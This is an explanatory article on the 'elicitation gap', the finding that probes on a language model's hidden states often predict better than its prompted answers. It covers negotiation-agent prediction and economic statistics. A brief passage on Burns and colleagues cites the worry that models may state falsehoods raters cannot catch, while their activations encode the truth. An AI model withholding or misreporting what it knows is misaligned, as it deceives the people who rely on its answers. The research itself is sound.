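# The elicitation gap: what a language model's hidden states reveal that its prompted answers do not

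## Two ways to get a prediction from a language model

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given some text. Most people use one by typing a question and reading the reply. A researcher who has the model's weights can also record the many thousands of intermediate numbers it computes while processing the question, and fit a small statistical model that predicts the answer from them. On a number of tasks, this second method scores higher than the first. The elicitation gap is the difference between the two scores for the same model on the same task.

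The gap matters to anyone who wants good predictions. It also matters to anyone who judges a model by its replies, because a model may give a poor reply even when its hidden states contain the information needed for a good one.

### From the prompt to the next word

*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) introduces its study of negotiating AI agents with an example. Alice and Bob are AI agents, and in the fourth round of haggling Bob offers $5,000 for something Alice is selling. The task is to predict whether she will accept. A third model, which takes no part in the game, receives the public facts and the dialogue so far in a prompt that ends with `{"decision": "`. The next word should be "accept" or "reject". One of the models the paper uses for this is Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26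 layers.

The software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each. These vectors then pass through the model's layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as making two additions to the vector at each position. An attention block adds a weighted mixture of information from the current and earlier positions, so that the vector at "5,000" can reflect who made the offer. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state, or an activation.

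Each hidden state in the 32-layer model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 4,096 numbers, so a single token has 131,072 across all the layers. Researchers who want one vector for the whole prompt often take the one at the last token, because each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last draws on the entire prompt.

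After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's final hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software then either samples the next token from these probabilities or takes the most probable one. That token is the model's direct answer, which in Alice's case might be "reject".

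### Three readouts

A readout is any procedure that turns a language model's computation into a prediction. Text is the readout everyone can use, but it gives the least information, since a yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit.

Answer-token probabilities keep more. From the logits z of the two candidate words one computes

p(accept) = exp(z_accept) / (exp(z_accept) + exp(z_reject)),

which ignores the rest of the vocabulary and separates a firm "reject" from a near tie. This requires access to the logits. Many commercial interfaces expose the top 20, according to Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*. Hidden states require the weights themselves, so outsiders can study them only in models whose developers have released the weights.

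Fedzechkina and colleagues also measured how much information about an image remains at each level. They showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects, asked whether a target object, such as a blue sphere, was present, and trained small classifiers to recover other properties of the scene. From the hidden states, the classifiers could recover nearly everything, including the colours of background objects that the question never mentioned, though the target's position was harder to recover. The two logits for "Yes" and "No" mainly contained information relevant to the answer, such as how much noise the experimenters had added to the picture. With more logits, the classifiers could also recover the target's size and material.

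### Fitting a probe

To predict from a hidden state h, researchers fit a probe, usually a linear one:

score = w·h + b.

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no label the usual method is regularised logistic regression, which chooses w and b to minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, fit their probes this way, one for every layer, and pick the layer by its accuracy on separate validation data. Where the target is a number, such as the price Alice will name if she refuses, ridge regression keeps the same score and the same penalty and minimises squared error instead. The penalty is there for a reason. With 4,096 weights and a few hundred examples, an unpenalised probe can match every training label and still predict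 badly on new cases.

Training the probe changes only w and b, while the language model's weights stay frozen.

The model's own answer has almost the same form as a probe. Each logit is a weighted sum of the entries of the final hidden state, so the model favours "accept" over "reject" exactly when (u_accept − u_reject)·h is positive, where u_accept and u_reject are the two words' columns in the unembedding matrix and h is the state after a final normalisation step. A probe on the last layer replaces u_accept − u_reject, which was learned from general text, with a direction learned from labelled examples of sellers' decisions. A probe can also use a middle layer directly, whereas the model's answer depends on that layer only through the layers above it.

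### Scoring the two and taking the difference

Prompts can use labelled examples too. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved cases before the question. When Shapira and colleagues prompt a large model directly, they include up to 16 complete earlier games by the same agent. A method's label budget is the number of labelled examples it may use, whether in a prompt or for training. Methods being compared can have very different budgets. Choo and colleagues, for example, train probes on 1,600 labelled queries and compare them with prompts that contain four.

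Which score to use depends on the target. AUC is the probability that a random positive case (an offer that Alice accepted) receives a higher score than a random negative one; chance is 0.5. Macro-F1 takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each class, then averages these equally, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. For numerical targets, R-squared is one minus the ratio of the mean squared prediction error to the variance of the true values. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse. Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures only how well the predictions order the items.

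The gap is then

gap = S(probe) − S(prompted answer),

with the same model, the same test items and the same score S on both sides. It can be negative. Choo and colleagues take it over 920 test queries, with the probes on one side and the models' own written classifications on the other, and call what they find "structured but silent". A better prompt shrinks the number and a better choice of layer widens it, so a gap always describes a particular pair of readouts.

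The choice of score can also bias the comparison. AUC favors graded scores, and a bare "accept" or "reject" gives only two values, so a comparison by AUC should use p(accept) or ask the model to write down a probability. Even p(accept) can have an AUC below 0.5, as Shapira and colleagues note about their own results, because its direction, unlike a probe's, has not been aligned with the labels through training.

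### What the label is about

Experiments on the gap differ in what they try to predict, which affects what their results mean. The simplest target is a fact about the world. For example, "What is the capital of Connecticut?" has the same right answer, Hartford, for every model, and the training text probably contained it.

Alice's reply to the $5,000 offer is another party's decision, and no training text contains it. The label comes from a process outside the model under study, and part of that process, such as the lowest price Alice would take, may be hidden, so even the best possible predictor will sometimes be wrong. A direct answer may also be wrong if the model describes what a sensible seller would do instead of what Alice will do.

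The last kind of target is the model's own correctness. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let a model answer each question freely, then labelled the answer 1 if it matched the true one and 0 if it did not. They dropped questions that the model declined to answer. The same question about Connecticut can therefore have the label 1 for one model and 0 for another. They compared several ways to predict this label for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, applying each at the tokens that spell out the answer. The lowest logit among those tokens gave an AUC of 0.75, asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.74, and a probe gave 0.85.

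A result like that needs to be compared with an input-only baseline, a predictor trained on the question or on simple features of it, without any hidden states. Some questions are harder than others, and a probe may pick up difficulty from the wording. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the rate of correct answers ranged from 19.5 to 62.2 per cent across question categories, and the hidden state added about three percentage points or less over the strongest input-only baseline, which is within the noise. The same study notes that refusal differs from correctness because the model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so some trace of that decision must exist in the late hidden states.

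### Where the method came from

Probing began as a diagnostic tool. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to work from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to see which grammatical and semantic properties they encoded, and to a 2016 study that did the same with the hidden states of a translation network. The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), who, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to the hidden states h at each layer of image-recognition networks. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost continuously with depth, from 0.99 at the raw image to 0.31 at the last block. The main objection to probing, which Belinkov also records, is that a probe shows that a property correlates with the hidden states, but the network may not use that property to produce its output.

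Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, worried that models would produce falsehoods their human raters could not catch, and looked for a way to read answers from activations without labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No", and fitted a linear probe so that the two probabilities of truth summed to one and were not both near a half. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe reached 71.2 per cent accuracy, against 67.2 for the models' calibrated answers. Logistic regression on the same hidden states, with labels, reached 83.7. The gap was therefore 4 points without labels and 16.5 with them. The 4-point gap depends on how the unsupervised probe was scored. Its training does not determine which of its two groups means "yes", and Burns and colleagues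 used whichever assignment did better on each test set. They also put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8. Burns and colleagues reported that their probes transferred across unrelated tasks, and took this as a hint of a general representation of truth. Orgad and colleagues later found that their own error-detecting probes transferred only between tasks that call for similar skills.

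### The limit set by the input

It is tempting to read a high-scoring probe as evidence that the hidden state contains something the prompt lacked. For a model with fixed weights that is impossible in a precise sense. The hidden state H is a deterministic function of the prompt X, and the data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio already invoked in 2016, then gives

I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; X)

for any label Y, where I is mutual information, the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If Alice's lowest price appears nowhere in the prompt and has left no trace in her messages, no probe on any layer will recover it.

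The weights do supply the association between "capital of Connecticut" and Hartford, which the model learned in training. Mutual information does not reflect this contribution because it describes an ideal predictor that already has the full joint distribution of questions and answers, and so needs no language model. For this reason, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) could reach the result, which it calls "stunning", that a language model's representations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence.

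There is now a proof that current models also lose almost no information about the prompt when they compute their hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) shows that for practically every setting of a transformer's weights, two different prompts produce two different last-token states, and that ordinary training preserves this. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same state. The proof does not cover every engineering choice (rounding numbers to a few levels can make two states identical), and a state that identifies the prompt in principle may still be hard to decode. The paper's algorithm rebuilds the prompt from the states at all positions in a layer, and efficient recovery from the last state alone is left to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise attributes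 the difficulty to the computation needed to find the prompt, since a unique right answer exists.

The prompt and the hidden state thus hold the same information about Alice's decision, so the elicitation gap must concern how easily a simple procedure can extract it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hex dump of an image file. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph helps a person who has to run. A linear probe trained on a few hundred labels can do very little computation of its own, so it succeeds only where the model's layers have already put acceptances and rejections mostly on opposite sides of a plane. The unembedding matrix may divide the same space in a way that separates them less well. Mutual information cannot capture that difference because, as *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) objects,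 it presupposes a probe that matches the true distribution, which no probe trained on finite data does. Theories of usable information instead measure what a given family of predictors can extract.

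## Predicting a negotiator's next decision

Alice and Bob come from an experiment on predicting an unfamiliar negotiator's next decision. A company's purchasing agent, for example, might need to predict what a seller's agent will do next, using records of a few of that agent's earlier games. Shapira and colleagues made better predictions by feeding a small language model's hidden states and other features into a statistical model than by prompting a much larger language model. The hidden states carry useful information in one of the two games tested. The comparison with the larger model is harder to interpret, because the two methods differed in much more than whether they used hidden states or prompted answers.

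### The two games

Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, set out the rules of both games as part of a benchmark for language models that haggle.

In the bargaining game, Alice and Bob divide a sum of money M. Alice opens by proposing a share p for herself, and can attach a message arguing for it. Bob either accepts, which ends the game, or rejects and makes the next proposal himself. Each player has a discount factor of at most 1, δ_A for Alice and δ_B for Bob, which makes delay costly. A deal in round t pays

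Alice: M · δ_A^(t−1) · p

Bob: M · δ_B^(t−1) · (1 − p).

With a factor of 0.9, half of $10,000 is worth $5,000 in the first round and $4,050 in the third. If the players never agree, both get nothing.

Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that two rational players who know each other's discount factors and face no deadline agree in the first round. Alice gets (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A·δ_B) of the money, or 52.6 per cent when both factors are 0.9. The language-model agents in the experiment took 3.8 rounds on average in one group and 6.0 in the other, so a predictor has to learn how they actually play.

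In the negotiation game, Alice can sell Bob an item that is worth V_A to her and V_B to him, and they take turns naming a price. A sale at price p pays Alice p − V_A and Bob V_B − p, and delay does not reduce either payoff. A player can also leave for an outside option that yields zero surplus, and Shapira and colleagues count leaving as a rejection. Some negotiations last only one round. In both games, some configurations let each player see the other's discount factor or valuation, and others keep it private.

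The experiment has two prediction tasks. In response prediction, the agent under study has just received an offer, and the predictor estimates whether it will accept. The score is the AUC for each agent, averaged over agents. In proposal prediction, the agent is about to make an offer, and the predictor estimates the amount, as a share of the money in bargaining or relative to a reference price in negotiation. The score is R-squared, and Shapira and colleagues report the median over agents because a few agents have very negative values that would dominate a mean. They leave out first-round offers, which have no history.

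### Thirteen agents to learn from and 91 to predict

Thirteen language models from six companies, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, produced most of the training data. All 13 played under the same instructions, so these source agents differ only in the underlying model. They played 30,888 bargaining games and 30,940 negotiation games across 960 configurations of the rules, and made about 197,000 accept-or-reject decisions.

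The test agents come from a university hackathon in December 2025, in which 34 student teams competed for $2,000. The organisers allowed only two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, so the agents differ in the prompts, control logic and hand-written rules that students built around the model. Predicting their decisions after training on a different population of agents is hard because the training data doesn't show how a student's fallback rule behaves.

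Each version that a team submitted at a new stage of the competition counts as a separate agent, so some of the 91 are revisions of others. Ninety of the agents played bargaining and 60 played negotiation, for 4,921 games and 11,341 decisions in total. They played only ten configurations in bargaining and eight in negotiation, far fewer than the source agents did.

For each target agent, Shapira and colleagues draw K of its games as labelled examples, where K is 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16, and test on the rest. They repeat the draw with five random seeds. The target makes several decisions per game in bargaining but often just one in negotiation. Based on the dataset's averages, 16 games contain about 48 labelled decisions in bargaining and 21 in negotiation.

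### From a decision to a row in a table

The prediction system turns each decision into one row of a table, with four groups of columns.

The first group describes the game in numbers. In bargaining it has 24 columns, including the round, the deadline, the sum of money, the discount factors, the current offer, and the offers and responses of the previous five rounds. In negotiation it has 25, including the price divided by the value of the buyer's outside option. No predictor in the experiment receives any value that is private to either player.

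The second group represents the messages. A small sentence encoder, MiniLM, converts them into a vector of 384 numbers. Principal component analysis then reduces these to 5 by keeping the directions along which the vectors vary most.

The third group comes from a model that Shapira and colleagues call the Observer. They try Google's Gemma-2-2B, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B in this role, all with frozen weights. The Observer receives the public state of the game and the dialogue so far, in a prompt that ends with `{"decision": "`. The researchers discard its next word and keep its hidden states from layers between 60 and 90 per cent of the way up. They average over these layers so that they don't have to choose a best one, then compress the average with principal component analysis. For proposal prediction, the prompt ends with a cue for a dollar amount instead. The Observer's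 prompt never includes the target's K earlier games.

The last group of columns marks which agent made the decision. Two agents may respond differently to the same offer, and these columns let the predictor separate the target's habits from the source agents'. With K = 0 the columns are useless, because no training row belongs to the target.

The rows then go to TabPFN, a neural network for tables. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a model pretrained on a large collection of synthetic tables. Given labelled rows as input, it predicts the labels of new rows without further training. The experiment uses version 2.6. For each target, TabPFN receives up to 3,000 source decisions, about 230 from each of the 13 agents, and all the target's decisions in its K games. It can fit curved boundaries and interactions between columns, so it is a more flexible way to decode hidden states than a linear probe.

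The comparison model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is far larger than any of the Observers and is the model the hackathon agents ran on. It receives the current game, the dialogue and the target's K games in a prompt, and predicts the next decision directly. A separate baseline uses the same TabPFN and labels but no Observer columns, which shows how well game and text features predict the decision on their own.

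### Results with sixteen games

At K = 16, the best Observer raises the AUC for predicting responses in bargaining from 0.791 with game and text features to 0.831, while prompted Gemini gets 0.770. In negotiation, the AUC is 0.852 with the best Observer, 0.803 with game and text features, and 0.785 with prompted Gemini.

So TabPFN beats Gemini by about two points in each game before the hidden states are added. Adding the Observer's hidden states accounts for the remaining four or five points, which shows that they contain useful information TabPFN cannot get from the other columns as encoded. But because the baseline includes no prompted answer, this gain doesn't show that a prompt would have failed to elicit the same information.

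"Best" also means the highest-scoring of three Observers on the test agents. The choice matters little in bargaining, where the three score 0.831, 0.826 and 0.812. In negotiation, the Gemma Observer scores only 0.826, a gain of 2.3 points, compared with 4.9 for the best Observer.

For the next offer in bargaining, the baseline of game and text features gives a median R-squared of 0.622 at K = 16, and the three Observers give between 0.673 and 0.676. On a $10,000 split, the Gemma Observer cuts the typical error from $552 to $473, or 14 per cent. The benefit is larger without examples of the target's play (K = 0), where one of the Observers raises R-squared from 0.366 to 0.506. These scores are noisy. At K = 16 the reported standard errors are 0.05 for the baseline and 0.02 to 0.03 for the Observers, so the improvement is about one standard error of the difference if the two errors are independent.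 All three Observers improve on the baseline, which is some reassurance, but their results come from the same agents and games.

The Observer makes no clear difference to predictions of offers in negotiation. Game and text features alone score 0.857, and the Observers score between 0.845 and 0.862, with standard errors of 0.09. The offer history seems to be enough to predict offers.

Gemini is much worse at predicting amounts than accept-or-reject decisions. Its median R-squared for amounts at K = 16 is −0.3 in bargaining and 0.506 in negotiation. This may be partly because language models write numbers that are poorly calibrated for regression, which would be a weakness of using text to read out quantities.

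### Which columns matter

Shapira and colleagues also remove one group of columns at a time, using the Gemma Observer at K = 16. In bargaining, removing the Observer columns lowers the AUC from 0.831 to 0.791, and removing the identity columns lowers it to 0.779. Removing the text columns barely changes it (0.833). The Observer and identity columns together score 0.783 without any game features, close to the 0.796 of game features and identity. The two-billion-parameter Observer has evidently turned the description of a bargaining position into numbers nearly as useful as the hand-built game features.

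In negotiation, removing the game features lowers the AUC from 0.826 to 0.615. The Observer and identity columns alone give 0.604, slightly below the 0.621 from the sentence encoder and identity columns. The game's structure suggests why the game features matter so much. Three of the eight configurations last one round, in which the responder gains by accepting any price better than its own valuation. When the valuation is public, one game column is almost exactly this comparison of price and valuation for the buyer. The Observer's prompt contains the same numbers, but TabPFN can't recover the comparison well from the compressed hidden states.

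The negotiation scores also vary in ways that make a gain of a few points hard to trust. In the paper's appendix, game features alone reach 0.827, which is higher than the game-and-text baseline (0.803) and level with the full Gemma system. Adding the identity columns, which mark the agent, should help or at worst do little harm, but the score with them is 0.779, almost five points lower. In bargaining, the score rises from 0.756 to 0.796 with the same addition.

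The size of the Observer's contribution in negotiation thus depends on which row of the ablation is the baseline. Gemma's hidden states add 1.1 points to game features alone, 2.3 to game, text and identity columns, and 3.6 to game and identity columns. Most of Gemma's advantage therefore disappears against the strongest simple baseline. In bargaining, the corresponding gains are 3.7, 4.0 and 3.7, so the result holds up with each baseline.

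According to the main description, the text columns cover the dialogue so far, but the detailed specification in the appendix encodes only the current round's messages. The Observer's prompt contains the whole dialogue. If the specification is right, some of the Observer's gain may come from earlier messages that the baseline never received, and a sentence encoder applied to the full dialogue might recover part of it. The baseline also represents the text with only 5 numbers, which is very few. Shapira and colleagues chose 5 because it did slightly better than 30 in pilot runs of the baseline at K = 0. That was a reasonable basis for the choice, but it doesn't establish how much a richer text representation would add at K = 16.

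### One model read two ways

Measuring an elicitation gap in the strict sense requires comparing a model's hidden states with its own answers. None of these comparisons does that, but an appendix to the paper does. Shapira and colleagues take p(accept) from the same forward pass of Gemma-2-2B that produces the hidden states. They then give TabPFN the hidden states, p(accept), or both, with the same source decisions and the same K = 16 games as labels. These are the AUCs, with standard errors in brackets.

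| Columns given to TabPFN | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| p(accept) | 0.585 (0.010) | 0.464 (0.015) |
| Hidden states | 0.701 (0.008) | 0.536 (0.013) |
| Game features | 0.756 (0.010) | 0.827 (0.014) |
| Game features and p(accept) | 0.767 (0.009) | 0.831 (0.014) |
| Game features and hidden states | 0.793 (0.008) | 0.838 (0.013) |
| Game features, p(accept) and hidden states | 0.791 (0.008) | 0.835 (0.013) |

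In bargaining, the two readouts differ by 11.6 points when each is used alone. Labels can't explain the gap, because both readouts had the same ones. Some gap is expected, because one readout is a single number, the model's preference between two words, and the other is a vector. The claim is that this single number discards information about the seller that the model's middle and upper layers contain.

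Much of the information missing from p(accept) is available in the game features, though. When TabPFN already has those features, adding p(accept) gives a gain of 1.1 points and adding the hidden states gives 3.7, a gap of 2.6 points. This smaller gap is more relevant to someone who wants to predict a bargaining agent, since they would have the offers and the deadline. Adding p(accept) to a table that already includes the hidden states doesn't help.

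Without game features, the gap in negotiation is 7.2 points, but TabPFN's AUC is below chance with Gemma's p(accept), at 0.464, and barely above chance with the hidden states, at 0.536. Used directly, with no fitting, p(accept) has an AUC of 0.403, so the agents tended to reject the offers to which Gemma gave a higher probability of acceptance. Reversing this score would give 0.597, which is better than the hidden states' 0.536, but choosing the direction after looking at the test data would be cheating. A few labelled games of the target might be enough to choose it fairly, but fitting TabPFN on 3,000 source decisions only raised the AUC to 0.464, perhaps because the source agents' decisions relate to Gemma's probabilities differently from the hackathon agents' decisions.

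With game features included, scores in negotiation span 1.1 points, from 0.827 (standard error 0.014) to 0.838 (standard error 0.013). A paired test on the same agents could be more sensitive, and Shapira and colleagues report paired intervals for their layer-by-layer results. But the standard errors are probably too small, because they are calculated as if every combination of agent and random seed were a separate observation, so 39 negotiation agents count as 195. If the five seeds gave identical scores for each agent, the correct standard errors would be 2.2 times as large. Revised versions of one team's entry probably resemble each other too, which would make the observations even less independent. On this evidence, Gemma's hidden states add nothing detectable to the game features in negotiation, whereas the 3.7-point difference in bargaining is about three standard errors of an unpaired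 difference, using the reported standard errors.

The same appendix repeats the comparison with the other two Observers. Hidden states plus game features give similar results for all three models, from 0.763 to 0.793 in bargaining and from 0.837 to 0.863 in negotiation. Llama's 0.763 is only 0.7 points above the game features alone, so the gain in bargaining is less uniform than the narrow range suggests. The direct probabilities vary much more. They score 0.548 for Gemma, 0.577 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen3 in bargaining, and 0.403, 0.446 and 0.717 in negotiation.

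Qwen3's score of 0.717 does not fit the general claim that small models can't express what they represent about a negotiation. It required no labels, yet it is 18 points higher than the score from Gemma's hidden states, which did. Shapira and colleagues call it an outlier and do not average it with the others. They give no score for Qwen3's hidden states without game features, so we don't know whether those states predict decisions in negotiation better or worse than its prompted answers, or by how much.

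A possible explanation is how developers trained the three models. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) used the same p(accept) readout to predict human players' decisions, and compared 120 pairs of models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The "base" model, without that training, predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons over several rounds of play, but the assistant versions did better in first rounds, before any history had built up. In the paper's list of models, Qwen3-1.7B is the name of an assistant version, while Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B are the names of base models. The hackathon negotiations averaged 2.6 rounds, so many decisions in them resemble first-round play. In the study of human players, the assistant version predicted better in only one of the 26 valid negotiation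 pairs, and that was Qwen3-0.6B, the next model down in size from Qwen3-1.7B. Neither paper makes this connection, and testing it would require the base version of Qwen3-1.7B.

Gemma's poor probabilities also seem to depend partly on whom it is predicting. For human players, the same Gemma-2-2B's p(accept) has a correlation with acceptance of 0.43 in bargaining and 0.36 in negotiation. These correlations aren't directly comparable with the AUCs, because they pool all decisions while the AUCs compare decisions within one agent. Still, p(accept) ranks human decisions moderately well and ranks those of the students' agents backwards, so its failure on the agents isn't simply due to information being lost on the way to the output.

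### What the prompted model was missing

Shapira and colleagues conclude that hidden representations "expose decision-relevant signals that direct prompting does not reliably surface". The comparison with Gemini is the most prominent evidence for this conclusion, but also the weakest.

Gemini is a different model from the Observer, and its larger size should give it an advantage, as Shapira and colleagues point out. But the comparison can't show whether Gemma would have answered better with a better prompt. It also can't show whether Gemini's own hidden states contain more than its answers, because Gemini's weights are closed.

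The larger problem is that TabPFN received more labels than Gemini. Both received the target's K games, but TabPFN also received up to 3,000 decisions by other agents, so Gemini had no labels at K = 0 while TabPFN still had thousands. In negotiation, Gemini scores 0.486 at K = 0, and the system with the Gemma Observer scores 0.738. Hidden states can't account for most of that 25-point gap, given how little they achieve alone in this game. With 16 games in the prompt, which contain about 21 labelled decisions on average, Gemini scores 0.785 and the gap to the same system shrinks to 4 points. Since so few labels raise its score by 30 points, Gemini might gain more from a sample of the source population's decisions, which the experiment did not include in its prompt.

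The two evaluations also differ in smaller ways. Gemini's averages cover 65 bargaining agents and 33 negotiation agents, with at most 30 test decisions for each agent, seed and value of K, while TabPFN's cover 72 and 39 agents, with up to 500. Shapira and colleagues also say the prompted model must commit to an answer. If that means a bare "accept" or "reject", AUC puts it at a disadvantage, as it does any two-valued score.

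Gemini also ran with its reasoning switched off. In a pilot on five agents per game, Shapira and colleagues allowed it up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer. In bargaining at K = 16, reasoning raised its AUC from 0.733 to 0.806, more than the 6.1-point gap between the two methods in the main results, but the Observer system scored 0.881 on the same agents. At K = 8, Gemini with reasoning scored 0.860 and the Observer system 0.857. In negotiation, reasoning raised Gemini's score from 0.492 to 0.700 at K = 0, above the Observer system's 0.623, but lowered it from 0.720 to 0.642 at K = 16. With only five agents, these changes may be mostly noise. The pilot cost about $31, and the researchers did not run the full set of agents, which they estimated would cost $235.

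The other appendices don't remove the remaining differences between what Gemini and TabPFN are given, since no condition gives Gemini any source decisions or limits TabPFN to the target's games. Shapira and colleagues mention exploratory runs that used only hackathon agents, but don't report the results. They also don't try adding Gemini's prediction to the table as another column, which would let the same learner use both its answer and the Observer's hidden states, with the same labels.

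The comparison within Gemma gives TabPFN the same labels in both cases, and it is the reason to believe there is a gap in bargaining. Its limitation is that the Observer's prompt describes only the current game, so p(accept) estimates what a generic player would do in that position, without evidence of how this one behaves. The hidden states come from the same prompt, so they lack that evidence too, but TabPFN can relate a whole vector to the target's record in more ways than it can relate one number. Putting the 16 games in Gemma's prompt, and reading both p(accept) and the hidden states from that pass, would show whether the gap remains when the model has evidence of how the target behaves.

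## Estimating economic statistics for counties and firms

The share of mortgages in arrears in Orange County, California, is a published figure, so unlike a negotiator's next decision, it may have appeared in a language model's training text. A model that was not trained on the figure may still have learned enough about the county to estimate it well. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) of the Bank of England tested whether such estimates are better when they come from a model's hidden states than when the model writes them down. The test covers 46 variables describing regions and companies, and in the main comparisons both kinds of estimate come from the same model.

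### The prompt, the probe and the test

Every prompt is an unfinished sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". The main model is Meta's Llama 3 8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. For the text readout, the model completes the sentence and a script extracts the number. For the probe, Buckmann and colleagues take the hidden state at the last token in layer 25 and fit a ridge regression that predicts the true value from its 4,096 entries. They chose layer 25 because it gave the best results. This choice can't have inflated the scores much, because the layers they tried gave similar results except for layer 5, the earliest.

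The five datasets cover 3,142 US counties, 401 German districts, 374 UK districts, 244 EU regions and 1,986 listed US companies. The regional figures are from 2019 and the company figures from 2022. Both dates fall before the models' knowledge cut-offs, so a model could in principle recall the exact values.

Counties in the same state tend to resemble each other. With a random split, a probe could learn from some of Alabama's counties that incomes there are low, then score well on the rest. Buckmann and colleagues therefore keep all of a state's counties on the same side of the split. They train on about four-fifths of the data, test on the remaining states, and repeat the five-fold procedure 25 times. They group the EU data by country, and the UK and German data by larger administrative region. The companies are not grouped, so similar firms can end up in both the training and test sets.

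The score is Spearman's rank correlation, and a point here means 0.01. Rank correlation is a sensible choice for comparing a trained method with an untrained one because it does not depend on having the right units or the right average, both of which a probe learns from its labels. Buckmann and colleagues also drop written answers that are plainly out of range, such as an unemployment rate above 50 per cent, and score both readouts on the remaining items.

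### Where the gap appears

The table gives a selection of the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Variable | Probe | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Life expectancy, US counties | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days late, US counties | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Total assets, US companies | 0.94 | 0.81 |
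| Price-to-book ratio, US companies | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Government employees per 1,000 people, German districts | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Unemployment rate, EU regions | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Burglaries per 100,000 people, EU regions | 0.55 | −0.43 |

The probe scores higher than the text on 39 of the 46 variables and ties on one, the average house price in UK districts, where both score 0.94. The text scores higher on population in the US and the UK, unemployment in the US and the EU, life expectancy in the EU, and the price-to-book ratio. People often quote all of these figures except the price-to-book ratio. Buckmann and colleagues find that the probe's advantage is larger where the text is less accurate, which is mostly on less common statistics.

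The test itself may also help explain the EU exceptions. A probe that ranks Greek regions was trained without any of them, so it must infer Greece's overall unemployment level from the hidden state. The probe's score for EU unemployment ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 across the 25 repeats, which suggests that the score depends heavily on which countries are left out of training.

The model's written answers and the probe's estimates have different kinds of errors. For population, the written answers are exact for many counties, especially large ones, while the probe's estimates are close but never exact. For other variables, the written answers repeat a few values, while the probe's estimates are spread out. Llama gave the same number of hospital beds per 1,000 inhabitants for every German district, so its answers can't be used to rank them. The probe also ranks counties better than the written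 answers do within most large states, for every variable that could be tested except population, so it does more than separate rich states from poor ones.

For US counties and companies, the mean gap is 16 points for both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and larger for two smaller models. Two variables raise that average considerably: businesses per 100,000 people and companies' cost-to-revenue ratio. For these, the text answers are nearly useless and the gap exceeds 60 points. In the published scores for the 8B model, the median gap across all 18 variables is about 12 points, and the mean without those two is about 10. The 70B model's hidden states came from a heavily compressed copy and its text answers from the full model, which if anything puts the probe at a disadvantage. Buckmann and colleagues leave larger open models, such as Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek V3, to future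 work.

The largest gap, 98 points for burglaries in EU regions, arises because the written answers rank the regions backwards, as Gemma's p(accept) did with the students' negotiating agents. Reversing the ranking would give a correlation of 0.43 and reduce the gap to 12 points.

A written number also leaves out the probabilities the model gave to other numbers. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trained probes to predict how a language model would continue a series of numbers. Before the model had generated any token, the probes predicted the order of magnitude of its answer with over 90 per cent accuracy, and also estimated the mean and median of its possible answers. Such a mean would vary more smoothly between counties than a single rounded figure. Buckmann and colleagues compare the probe only with the written number, so the gap they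 report may be wider than one measured against the model's probabilities for all possible answers.

### Other prompts and longer reasoning

Buckmann and colleagues also tried asking an ordinary question, giving five solved examples, and telling the model to think carefully before answering. Prompting the model with an unfinished sentence worked best on average and almost always produced a number. With five examples, the model gave a usable answer for mortgage arrears in only 20 per cent of counties.

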